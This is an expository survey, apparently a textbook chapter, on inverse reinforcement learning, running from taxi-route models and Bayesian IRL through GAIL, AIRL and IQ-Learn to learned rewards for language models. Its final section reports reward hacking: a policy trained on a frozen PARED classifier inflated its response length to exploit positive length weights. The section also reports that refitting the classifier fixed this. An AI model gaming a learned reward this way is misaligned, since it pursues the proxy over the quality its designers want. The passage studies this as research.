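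A model that gives every path a probability can also be used to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which a single best route can't. Bayes' rule turns the path probabilities into probabilities for each destination. For example, a taxi heading west is probably not going to the eastern suburbs if that would be an inefficient route. In the follow-up, these predictions had somewhat smaller errors, both early in the trip and near its end, than those of Predestination, a system that assumes drivers minimise travel time.

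### When the environment involves chance

Many actions, unlike a taxi's left turn, have uncertain outcomes. For environments with such actions, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied each path's weight, e^(θ·f_ζ), by the probabilities of the transitions along it. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a main road has a reward of 0 and a shortcut has a reward of 3 when it is clear and −10 when it is jammed, which happens half the time. The shortcut's average reward is −3.5. Under the approximation, its total weight is 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻¹⁰, or about 10, and the main road's is 1. The model therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut 91 percent of the time. It also predicts that the shortcut is almost always clear, as if the driver could choose whether it is jammed. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement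 Learning* explains that the model penalizes a lucky outcome only by the negative logarithm of its probability, which a high enough reward outweighs. In this example, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69.

The mistake distorts the rewards that the learner infers. A driver who takes the shortcut 3 percent of the time is behaving sensibly. If the learner knows the penalty for a jam, it can fit the approximate model to that driver only by assigning a reward of −2.8 to the shortcut when it has no jam. A navigation program that used this reward would avoid the shortcut even when the radio reported no traffic there.

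*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) traces the problem to the entropy being maximised. The entropy of a whole path combines the randomness of the driver's choices with the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours risky actions, which add environmental randomness. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the driver's choices. It adds up the entropy of each action given what the driver has already seen, so the state of the shortcut can't influence the decision to enter it.

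The policy that matches the expert's features with the greatest causal entropy satisfies three equations, known as the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the same policy, including a bonus for the entropy of later choices. The first equation averages over the next states before exponentiating, so the shortcut has a value of −3.5 and the driver takes it 3 percent of the time.

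In the ordinary equations for an optimal policy, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, which exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that repeatedly applying the softened equations brings any starting guess closer to their unique solution, with each step multiplying the remaining distance by at most γ. The learner solves these equations for its current reward weights, compares the resulting feature totals with the expert's, and adjusts the weights as before.

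On the toy road, the solution is a driver who stays in a clear right lane only 59 percent of the time but hits only one slow car in about 20,000. Choosing the left lane loses little reward, so that mistake is common, while collisions lose a lot and are rare. The model can therefore give every recorded action a positive probability, and the frequency of each mistake is evidence of how much reward it loses. If a collision had a reward of −3 instead of −10, the driver would hit about one slow car in 40.

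Ziebart and colleagues also proved a guarantee about prediction, using a game like those in the previous section. The learner assigns a probability to each action, and an opponent then picks the expert's true behaviour from any that are consistent with the feature totals and the transitions. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the expert does. The causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss. The guarantee makes this policy a cautious prediction, but gives no reason to think that people randomise this way.

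In a test on a simulated helicopter, Ziebart and colleagues took a controller that hovered optimally, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning learned poor controllers from these flights, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy always did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. Ziebart and colleagues guarantee this result only when the true cost is quadratic, as it was in the test.

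### How strongly the expert prefers better actions

In the models so far, each extra unit of value makes an action e times as probable. A rationality parameter, β, adjusts how strongly value affects the expert's choices. In a single choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), and in the soft Bellman equations V becomes (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ). With β = 0, the expert chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, the expert approaches optimal behaviour. The entropy-regularised expert of Cao and colleagues follows the same model, with β equal to 1/λ.

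With two routes, the probability of the better one depends only on how much better it is:

P(better route) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

With β = 1, the model predicts that the driver takes the better route 73 percent of the time if the reward gap is 1, and 88 percent if it is 2. To infer the reward, the learner solves the formula for the gap. A driver who takes the better route nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1, so the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

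Those choices fit β = 1 with a gap of 2.2 and β = 10 with a gap of 0.22 equally well, so they do not reveal whether the driver has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weak one and chooses carefully. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so only that product can be inferred, in long tasks as well as in single choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that changing β rescales every inferred reward and difference in value but alters no sign or ranking, so the learner can still find the best policy.

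A price can provide the missing unit of reward. If a £2 toll on the better route makes the driver indifferent between the two, that route is worth £2 more than the other, and β is 1.1 per pound. When no such comparison is available, many programs set β to 1, which defines the unit of reward by how noisy the driver's choices are. If several demonstrators differ in skill, one unit of reward then means something different for each of them. The formula also assumes that mistakes that lose more reward are always rarer, so no value of β can describe someone who makes the same serious mistake every time.

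### Keeping a probability for every reward

If a driver takes the better route on ten days out of ten, any method that looks for the best-fitting reward will estimate an infinite gap in reward between the two routes, because a larger gap always fits the driver's choices better. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) avoids this by computing a probability for each possible reward instead of picking one.

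The method has three ingredients. The prior, P(R), is the learner's probability for each reward before it sees any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions if R is the true reward, and Ramachandran and Amir used the action-based model for it. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the record D:

P(R|D) ∝ P(R) × Π [ e^(βQ*(s, a; R)) / Σ e^(βQ*(s, b; R)) ]

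The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the sum runs over all actions b available in each pair's state. Q*(s, a; R) is the best return possible after taking action a in state s, so the model assumes that the demonstrator may choose a suboptimal action now but plans as if all its later actions will be optimal. In the soft Bellman equations, by contrast, Q accounts for the randomness of later choices.

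Suppose the learner considers gaps of 0, 1 and 2 between two routes equally likely, with β = 1, and the driver takes the first route on four days out of five. The likelihoods are 0.031, 0.077 and 0.072. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 17, 43 and 40 percent. If the driver instead takes the first route on 40 days out of 50, the posterior probabilities are 0.01, 66 and 34 percent. The learner is then almost certain that the driver prefers the first route, but still unsure by how much.

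With more than a few candidate rewards, calculating the sum becomes impractical. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves among the possible rewards and spends time near each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step requires the optimal values under the new reward, so the program must solve a planning problem every time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the likelihood can have several peaks, so a search for the most probable reward can stop at the wrong one.

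A posterior has the advantage of showing how much uncertainty about the reward remains. On the dry toy road, a driver with β = 1 almost never collides, whether a collision has a reward of −10 or −1,000. Watching the driver avoid a hundred slow cars would change the odds between these rewards by less than 1 percent. A learner that started with equal probabilities for the two would still have nearly equal probabilities afterwards, whereas a method that returned a single reward would have to pick one.

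The difference matters in the light rain described earlier, where the right lane is worth either 8.85 or about −65, depending on the collision reward, for an average of −28. Keeping left is worth 5.50 in either case, so the learner should keep left unless it puts the probability of the severe penalty below about 4.5 percent.

The same calculation shows how much it would help to ask the driver about the collision reward. With the answer, the learner would use the right lane in one case and keep left in the other, for an average of 7.2. Asking could therefore raise the learner's average by up to 1.7, while another hour of dry-road recordings would add almost nothing.

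These benefits depend on the prior, and the demonstrations do little to correct it in the cases where the learner needs it most. When the designer made the two collision rewards equally likely, they effectively decided that the car should keep left. Lazzati and Metelli's result about seemingly neutral priors suggests that designers can easily make such decisions by accident.

### The same model in economics

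Economists reached this model by a different route. In 1987, John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. In this approach, called dynamic discrete choice, the decision-maker always acts optimally, but the economist doesn't see everything that affects the decision. In each state, every action has the reward r(s, a) plus a private shock that changes from one decision to the next. For example, Zurcher might know that a mechanic is free today. The decision-maker sees the shocks and takes the best action, which looks random to anyone who can't see them.

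The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Kang proves that this model and maximum entropy IRL are the same. If independent Gumbel shocks with a mean of zero and a scale of one are added to the values Q(s, a), two facts follow:

- Action a comes out best with probability e^(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of such terms over all the actions.
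- The average value of the best action is log Σ e^(Q(s, a)).

These are the last two soft Bellman equations. The first, which defines Q, is the same in both models. An agent who maximises reward plus entropy also satisfies all three, because choosing probabilities to maximise average value plus entropy gives the same formulas. If the shocks have a different mean, the values shift by a constant but the choices stay the same.

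We therefore cannot tell from any record of states and actions whether a driver sometimes chooses at random or always has a good reason, but the two kinds of driver need different help. The driver with a gap of 2.2 uses the worse route one day in ten. If these are slips, a navigation program that always keeps the driver on the better route gains the driver 0.22 per trip on average. If the driver has private reasons, such as a parcel to collect, the shocks raise the average value of a free choice to ln 10, or 2.30, and the same program reduces it to 2.20.

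Economists usually infer rewards to predict what people will do under untried rules. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had changed so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and co-authors inferred preferences from the choices buyers made under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

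### Rewards from classification and regression

Rust's original method tries one set of reward parameters after another and solves the soft Bellman equations for each. Hotz and Miller's 1993 shortcut estimates the probability of each choice directly from the data and works back from these probabilities to the values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* develops this idea into GenPQR, a method that needs only standard machine-learning tools.

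It starts from log π(a|s), the fitting reward under which V is zero in every state. Potential shaping turns this reward into any of the others that fit, and the designer selects one of them by stating the average reward, g(s), of some reference policy μ in each state. An anchor action with a known reward is the simplest case. The program then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
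2. Estimate a function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × (the average of Q at the next step, when μ picks the next action), by running a regression repeatedly.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (the average of Q(s, b) over actions b drawn from μ) + g(s).

For the driver who takes the better of two routes nine times out of ten, the log probabilities are −0.105 for the better route and −2.303 for the worse one. If the worse route is the anchor, with a reward of zero, step 3 gives the better route a reward of 2.2, as before. In longer tasks, step 2 evaluates a fixed policy instead of searching for the best one, so the equation in that step is linear and the program never solves a planning problem.

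The 2025 paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method whose regression uses only data from times when the expert took the anchor action. The comparison uses a simulated task in which the true anchor reward is zero, and each result is an average over 100 runs.

| Trajectories and anchor action | DeepPQR's squared error | GenPQR's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 200, rare anchor | 2.60 | 0.91 |
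| 1,000, rare anchor | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500, common anchor | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 40 actions to choose from, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR's advantage is clear when anchor actions are scarce but small when they are common. Even with 2,500 trajectories, the rewards either method recovered had a correlation of only 0.73 with the true rewards. The simulated expert also followed the assumed model exactly, which a human expert would not.

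The paper also proves that step 1 alone is often sufficient. As long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the expert's policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so the log probabilities are enough to determine which policy is better.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly entropy-regularised IRL improves with more demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They measured the gap between learned and true behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log probabilities that the two give to the expert's trajectories. They proved that the excess divergence shrinks like 1/n with n trajectories, whereas earlier results guaranteed only that the learner's excess error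 shrinks like 1/√n. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore reduces the bound to a hundredth instead of a tenth. The squared error in the weights also shrinks like 1/n, and in deterministic environments that fit the model, no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

The error in the weights is measured in proportion to its effect on behaviour. In the two-route problem, the usual error of an estimated gap after n choices is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the better route. With p = 0.9, a hundred choices determine the gap of 2.2 to within about 0.33. For the toy-road driver who fails to pull out once in 20,000 times, the same formula gives an error of about 14 after a hundred slow cars, which is larger than the gap. The weighted measure multiplies the squared error by p(1 − p), so both cases count as equally accurate. A fast rate by this measure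 helps a learner that will drive on the same road, but it does not help with the collision penalty in the rain.

The GenPQR bound shows the same difficulty more directly, because it grows as the expert's rarest action becomes less probable. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends this kind of analysis to unknown transition probabilities and to a single continuous recording, in which successive observations depend on each other. Its bound separates the error due to estimating the policy from the error due to approximating the transitions.

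Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compared two ways of fitting the reward: maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, and solving a game in which a policy maximises reward plus entropy while the reward is chosen to favour the expert over that policy as much as possible. The two methods agree when data are unlimited, and in deterministic environments they agree on any record. When transitions are random, the outcomes in a limited record vary by chance, and the methods respond differently to this variation. The game remains convex, so the learner can solve it reliably, but the likelihood may have several peaks.

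### Routes for Google Maps

The taxi model had 22 features and was trained on about 1,850 trips. In 2024, Barnes and co-authors applied IRL to Google Maps, using 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters. They had much the same aim, to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent worldwide, and they believe the project is the largest published real-world application of IRL.

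The result shows that inferring a reward is practical on a road network far larger than Pittsburgh's. It is weaker evidence that the inferred reward reflects what travellers prefer, because a traveller who follows a suggested route may like it or may only trust the suggestion, and the recorded trip is the same in both cases. With more than three parameters for every trip, the reward can also adapt to individual roads, which helps to predict traffic on today's map but may be little help in predicting traffic on a road that has not been built.

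## Rewards learned by neural networks, from simulated robots to language models

Road maps provide features such as speed limits and turns, but a designer has to invent the features for a robot with dozens of joints or a program that writes text. The designer may leave out one that matters. On the toy road, for example, the lane-counting learner matched the expert's totals but still hit slow cars. Neural networks can construct features from raw measurements, so from about 2016 researchers began to use them for the reward as well as the policy.

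### From feature totals to the occupancy measure

The linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire used the occupancy measure of a policy π, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The return of a policy π under any reward r is the sum of r(s, a)ρ_π(s, a) over all state-action pairs, written r·ρ_π. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward, even if the reward is not a weighted sum of features.

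Feature expectations are weighted sums of the occupancy measure's values, μ_i(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a)φ_i(s), so matching them matches the occupancy measure only coarsely. The table gives the discounted visits to each state of the toy road for the expert and for the mixture a learner found when its only features were the two lanes.

| Policy | Right lane, clear | Right lane, slow car | Left lane | Collision |
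|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8.43 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Mixture that matches the lane totals | 7.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The lane features add up the first, second and fourth columns, giving 9.26 for both policies. The occupancy measure keeps the columns separate, so the collisions are obvious.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that feature matching compares only averages, even with the right features. Suppose an expert answers equal numbers of simple and hard questions, writing 100 words for each simple one and 300 for each hard one. A learner that always writes 200 words would match the expert's average length.

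Matching the whole occupancy measure, by contrast, is too strict. It determines the policy in every state the expert visits, because π(a|s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the total of ρ over all actions in that state. A learner that matched a short recording exactly would have to avoid every state the recording omits. A practical method needs a distance between occupancy measures that compares more than a few averages but still treats similar states alike.

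### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived such a measure from a general form of IRL. A learner looks for a reward under which the expert beats every other policy by as much as possible, and then for the best policy under that reward:

min over π, max over r of [ r·ρ_E − r·ρ_π − H(π) − ψ(r) ]

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy, and ψ(r) is a penalty that expresses which rewards the designer finds implausible. By the minimax theorem, the order of the two players does not matter. For a fixed policy, the reward player's best result is

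d(π) = max over r of [ r·(ρ_E − ρ_π) − ψ(r) ]

The policy therefore minimises a distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, and the penalty ψ determines which distance. With no penalty, any difference between the two measures can produce an unlimited gap in reward, so the policy must match the expert's measure exactly. If ψ is zero for weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, and infinite for all other rewards, d(π) is the distance between the feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

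Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a penalty that lies between these extremes. It allows any positive reward, but for each pair that the expert visits it charges r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ), in proportion to the number of visits. Subtracting this charge from r·(ρ_E − ρ_π) cancels the expert's reward and leaves the expert's average of log(1 − e⁻ʳ) minus the learner's average of r. Writing D for 1 − e⁻ʳ turns the distance into

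d(π) = max over D of [ E_expert log D(s, a) + E_learner log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, or discriminator, where D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the pair (s, a) came from the expert. The reward is r = −log(1 − D), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. A neural network can represent D, and the training loop is short:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
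2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy a little by ordinary reinforcement learning, and go back to step 1.

The learner never solves a complete planning problem and doesn't need a model of the transitions, but it must have an environment or simulator to practise in.

The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Suppose an expert takes the first of two routes 80 percent of the time and the learner takes each route half the time. The first route has a D of 0.62 and a reward of 0.96, and the second has a D of 0.29 and a reward of 0.34, so the learner shifts towards the first. When it takes that route 80 percent of the time, D is ½ for both routes and both rewards equal log 2, or 0.69.

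At that point the discriminator no longer contains a reward for the task. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so a new learner trained on it would learn nothing about which route to take. GAIL's reward reflects the remaining difference between the learner and the expert, so it vanishes as the learner succeeds. A large entropy bonus prevents an exact match, so some difference remains in that case. GAIL solves the apprenticeship problem but not the IRL problem, which matters when someone wants to reuse the reward in a different environment.

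### Methods that keep the reward

Guided cost learning, by Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), keeps the maximum entropy model of the last section and replaces its weighted sum of features with a neural network. The difficulty is the total Z, the sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues could calculate it on a road map, but nobody can do so for the movements of a robot arm. Guided cost learning estimates it from N sampled paths:

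Z ≈ (1/N) Σ e^(reward of path) / q(path)

where q is the probability with which the sampler produces each path. In the example with routes of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, Z is 0.95. A sampler that picks routes uniformly gets estimates of 1.58, 0.83 or 0.44 from single samples, which are right only on average. A sampler that picks each route as often as the model predicts gets exactly 0.95 every time. The method therefore alternates between fitting the reward and training a policy on it, because a policy trained on the current reward is a good sampler for it.

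Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), combines this idea with GAIL's loop by giving the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Only f has to be learned, because π(a|s), the learner's own probability for the action, is already known. When the learner matches the expert, D is still ½, but that now requires e^f = π(a|s). So f ends up as log π(a|s) rather than a constant, and it remains usable after training.

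The log probability is one of many rewards that fit the expert, and it mixes the reward of the task with shaping. AIRL is designed to separate the two using the networks g and h. The h terms have exactly the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb it and leave the reward in g. In the only solution for the three-state world with buttons, g(A) exceeds g(C) by 1.22, the same difference as followed earlier from assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

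AIRL makes the same assumption, because g does not take the action as an input. If the expert enjoys pressing button B itself, g will assign that pleasure to state B and the learner will misjudge a rewired world. Fu and colleagues' proof also requires deterministic transitions and states linked closely enough that no part of the reward can be mistaken for shaping.

Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), removes the contest between the two networks. It uses the soft Bellman equations of the last section, in which Q(s, a) determines both V(s) and the policy. Rearranging the first of them shows that Q determines the reward as well:

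r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average of V at the next state)

Under this reward, the policy that Q determines is already the best response, and its return plus entropy is V at the starting state. The minimum over policies in the general problem therefore has a known answer, and only a maximisation over Q remains:

J(Q) = (the expert's return under r) − (the average of V(s₀)) − ψ(r)

A single network replaces the discriminator and the policy, and the reward can be computed from Q afterwards. In the versions that Garg and colleagues recommend, ψ penalises large rewards. Since r depends on the next state, this penalty makes the calculation depend on the environment's transitions, which behavioural cloning ignores.

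### Results on robots, 2016 to 2021

Most tests of these methods took place in physics simulators, where the experimenters had written the true reward. They trained an expert on that reward, recorded a few of its runs, and scored the learner with the reward, which they had hidden from it. Ho and Ermon tried GAIL on nine tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On the tasks with simulated bodies, it nearly always earned at least 70 percent of the expert's return. On the humanoid, GAIL equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning earned no more than 60 percent of the expert's return. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a task with a reaching arm, and it didn't need the large amount of simulator practice that GAIL used.

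Finn and colleagues used a person's demonstrations to teach a real robot to put plates in a rack and pour almonds into a cup. Fu and colleagues tested whether learned rewards still worked after conditions changed. They moved the wall of a maze and, in another task, disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, then trained new policies on the rewards learned before the change. AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward in the maze. With the disabled robot, it produced movement that was useful but clearly worse than the true reward produced. Rewards that could also depend on the action failed in both tasks. Garg and colleagues later reported that IQ-Learn beat earlier methods on simulated robots and Atari games with much less practice.

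These experts were nearly optimal for a reward that a programmer could write in a few lines, so the results provide little evidence about tasks whose reward nobody can write.

### Writing text as a decision problem

Producing text fits the same framework, with everything specified except the reward. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text with the new token attached, so the transitions are deterministic and fully known. An episode ends with a special token or at a maximum length H, and the discount factor is usually 1.

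Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to give a high probability to each token of an example response, given the text before it. That is behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that it is also inverse reinforcement learning. They start from the IQ-Learn objective without a penalty on rewards. For one expert response, it is

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

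Adding and subtracting V(s_t) inside the sum gives two parts. The first is the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), which is the sum of log π(a_t|s_t). The second is the sum of V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}), which equals V(s₀) because the middle terms cancel and V is zero at the end of the response. This V(s₀) cancels with the one already in the objective, leaving the log-likelihood that SFT maximises.

The algebra is right, and it fits Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's finding that likelihood and the game agree on any record from a deterministic environment. But the argument depends on leaving out the penalty that distinguishes IQ-Learn from cloning, so the equivalence shows that an SFT model contains a reward in the same sense that any policy does. That reward is log π(a|s) plus any shaping term, and a learner that maximises it together with entropy recovers the SFT model.

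Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the occupancy measure. This proof needs a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the first argument excludes. They also measure the error relative to the reward that minimises the penalty, which is the same whatever the expert does, as with GAIL's reward of log 2.

Another reward, intended to improve on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the log probability of a token under the finished SFT model minus its log probability under a copy saved halfway through training. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.22, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets -0.69. Reinforcement learning on this reward pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it.

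They tested the method on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 example responses. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new models to the SFT models in 55 to 67 percent of comparisons on three sets of prompts. With the plain log probability as the reward, the figure was only 40 to 51 percent. Log probabilities are never positive, so that reward favours short responses. The gain therefore depends on subtracting the halfway copy's log probability, although the equivalence with IRL gives no reason to do so. The study did not compare the learned reward with a true reward.

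### Learning to reason from worked answers

Mathematical problems are a stricter test because a program can check the final answer. Reinforcement learning with such a verifier is the usual way to train models to reason. Two papers examine how closely a learner can match its results using demonstrations alone.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt adversarial IRL to written reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a second language model to classify the tokens of a solution as good or bad. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a token is good. Because a classifier trained only to separate the expert's text from the learner's could rely on style, Fanconi and colleagues label a learner's solution good when its final answer agrees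 with the expert's and bad otherwise. They also add corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples, such as ones with a plus sign changed to a minus.

The classifier can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after SFT, after R-AIRL with only the last token scored, and after training with a verifier.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science and other subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Medicine (MedReason) |
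|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 85.8 / 89.0 | 48.1 / 48.5 / 53.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 / 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 / 80.6 / 83.3 | 47.2 / 43.3 / 48.4 | 79.5 / 77.6 / 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 / 90.4 / 91.6 | 53.9 / 55.6 / 57.1 | 67.4 / 68.9 / 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine cases, by a wide margin in school mathematics and by little elsewhere. The verifier does better in all nine. R-AIRL is also more like a verifier than it sounds, because it compares final answers with the expert's. When the expert's answer is right, any answer that agrees with it is also right, and a designer could reward agreement directly. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy in school mathematics was 31 percent without the labels from this comparison and 56 percent with them.

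The learned reward can also be used to choose among sixteen sampled solutions, which raised accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 points. To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the largest drop in reward. With the Llama model, this drop was within one token of the change in 66 percent of solutions, compared with about 12 percent by chance. But the classifier had been trained on the same kinds of changes, so the test does not show how well it finds mistakes that models make on their own.

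Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use demonstrations that contain only questions and answers. SFT cannot teach a model to reason from these, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that might lead to it. Cai and colleagues avoid computing this sum by training the reward with a gradient they can estimate from samples. Much as in Ziebart and colleagues' method, this is the reward's average gradient over the expert's answers minus its average gradient over the learner's.

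The reward comes from a critic, a language model that reads an expert's answer and the learner's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives 1 if it picks correctly, and the learner receives 1 if the critic picks wrongly. Allowing ties solves a problem similar to GAIL's. Once the learner is as good as the expert, a critic that has to choose can only guess, so the learner's reward becomes random. In one setting that performed well, each tie gave the critic 0.55 and the learner a constant 0.6. The critic therefore did better to declare a tie whenever it was less than 55 percent sure.

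| Task and model size | SFT | Critic's reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematical problems. On DeepMath, the gain over SFT grows with the size of the model, but training with a verifier still scores 7 to 10 points higher. The method is intended for tasks without a verifier, so Cai and colleagues also tested it on poetry. GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model's poem better than the expert's in 25 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent after SFT. Unlike the mathematical results, this one depends on GPT-5's judgement.

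### Rewards that people can read

A neural critic may reward good answers for reasons that nobody can state. To avoid this, Wiliński and colleagues return to a short list of features. Their method, PARED, describes a whole response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish expert responses from the learner's. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is the expert's. Because the reward depends only on the listed features, the learner cannot pick up anything that the list omits.

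Half of the 4,000 demonstrations were for adult readers and half were for children, with a separate reward for each group. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. The table shows how often a Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred each trained model to the original.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
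| SFT, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

PARED improved both models after SFT. With Qwen, the classifier learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to combine the features, since simply maximising the two scores made the SFT model worse. With Gemma, maximising the scores worked much better than PARED. No true reward exists for this task, so the judge's ratings may partly reflect style.

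GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code), a method from 2025, makes the reward a computer program. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that best separate expert trajectories from others. Its developers tested it in a grid world and on tasks in Android phone apps, and reported that policies trained on the programs compared well with policies trained by imitation methods and on the true reward. An engineer can read such a program and correct it. For the toy road, the program might be four lines long, with one number for each state, and the engineer could question a collision penalty of −1,000, which demonstrations from dry roads could not correct.

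### When a policy exploits the learned reward

A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour gets the highest reward, including behaviour that neither the expert nor the learner early in training ever produced. If the learned reward is too high for some behaviour, training tends to produce that behaviour.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If training raises the learned return by m, the true return changes by at least

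m − 2H × (the largest error in the reward of any token)

For responses of 500 tokens and an error of at most 0.01 per token, the learned return must rise by more than 10 before the formula guarantees any true improvement. This guarantee is hard to use because the error bound must also hold for text that nobody has written yet, which is where exploitation happens.

PARED provides the clearest example. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, froze it and used it to train the Qwen model after SFT. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Responses grew because the classifier's weights on length and its square were positive for both groups of readers, which raised the scores of longer responses, although the products of length with other features also affected the scores. The win rate against the original model fell from 79.0 percent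 after SFT alone to 58.1 percent.

Refitting the classifier on the learner's recent responses removed the problem. The average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8 percent. Dropping length from the list of features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7 percent for the frozen classifier and 84.6 percent for the refitted one. This remedy is simpler, but it requires the designer to know which feature the policy will exploit, which the readable weights showed in this case.

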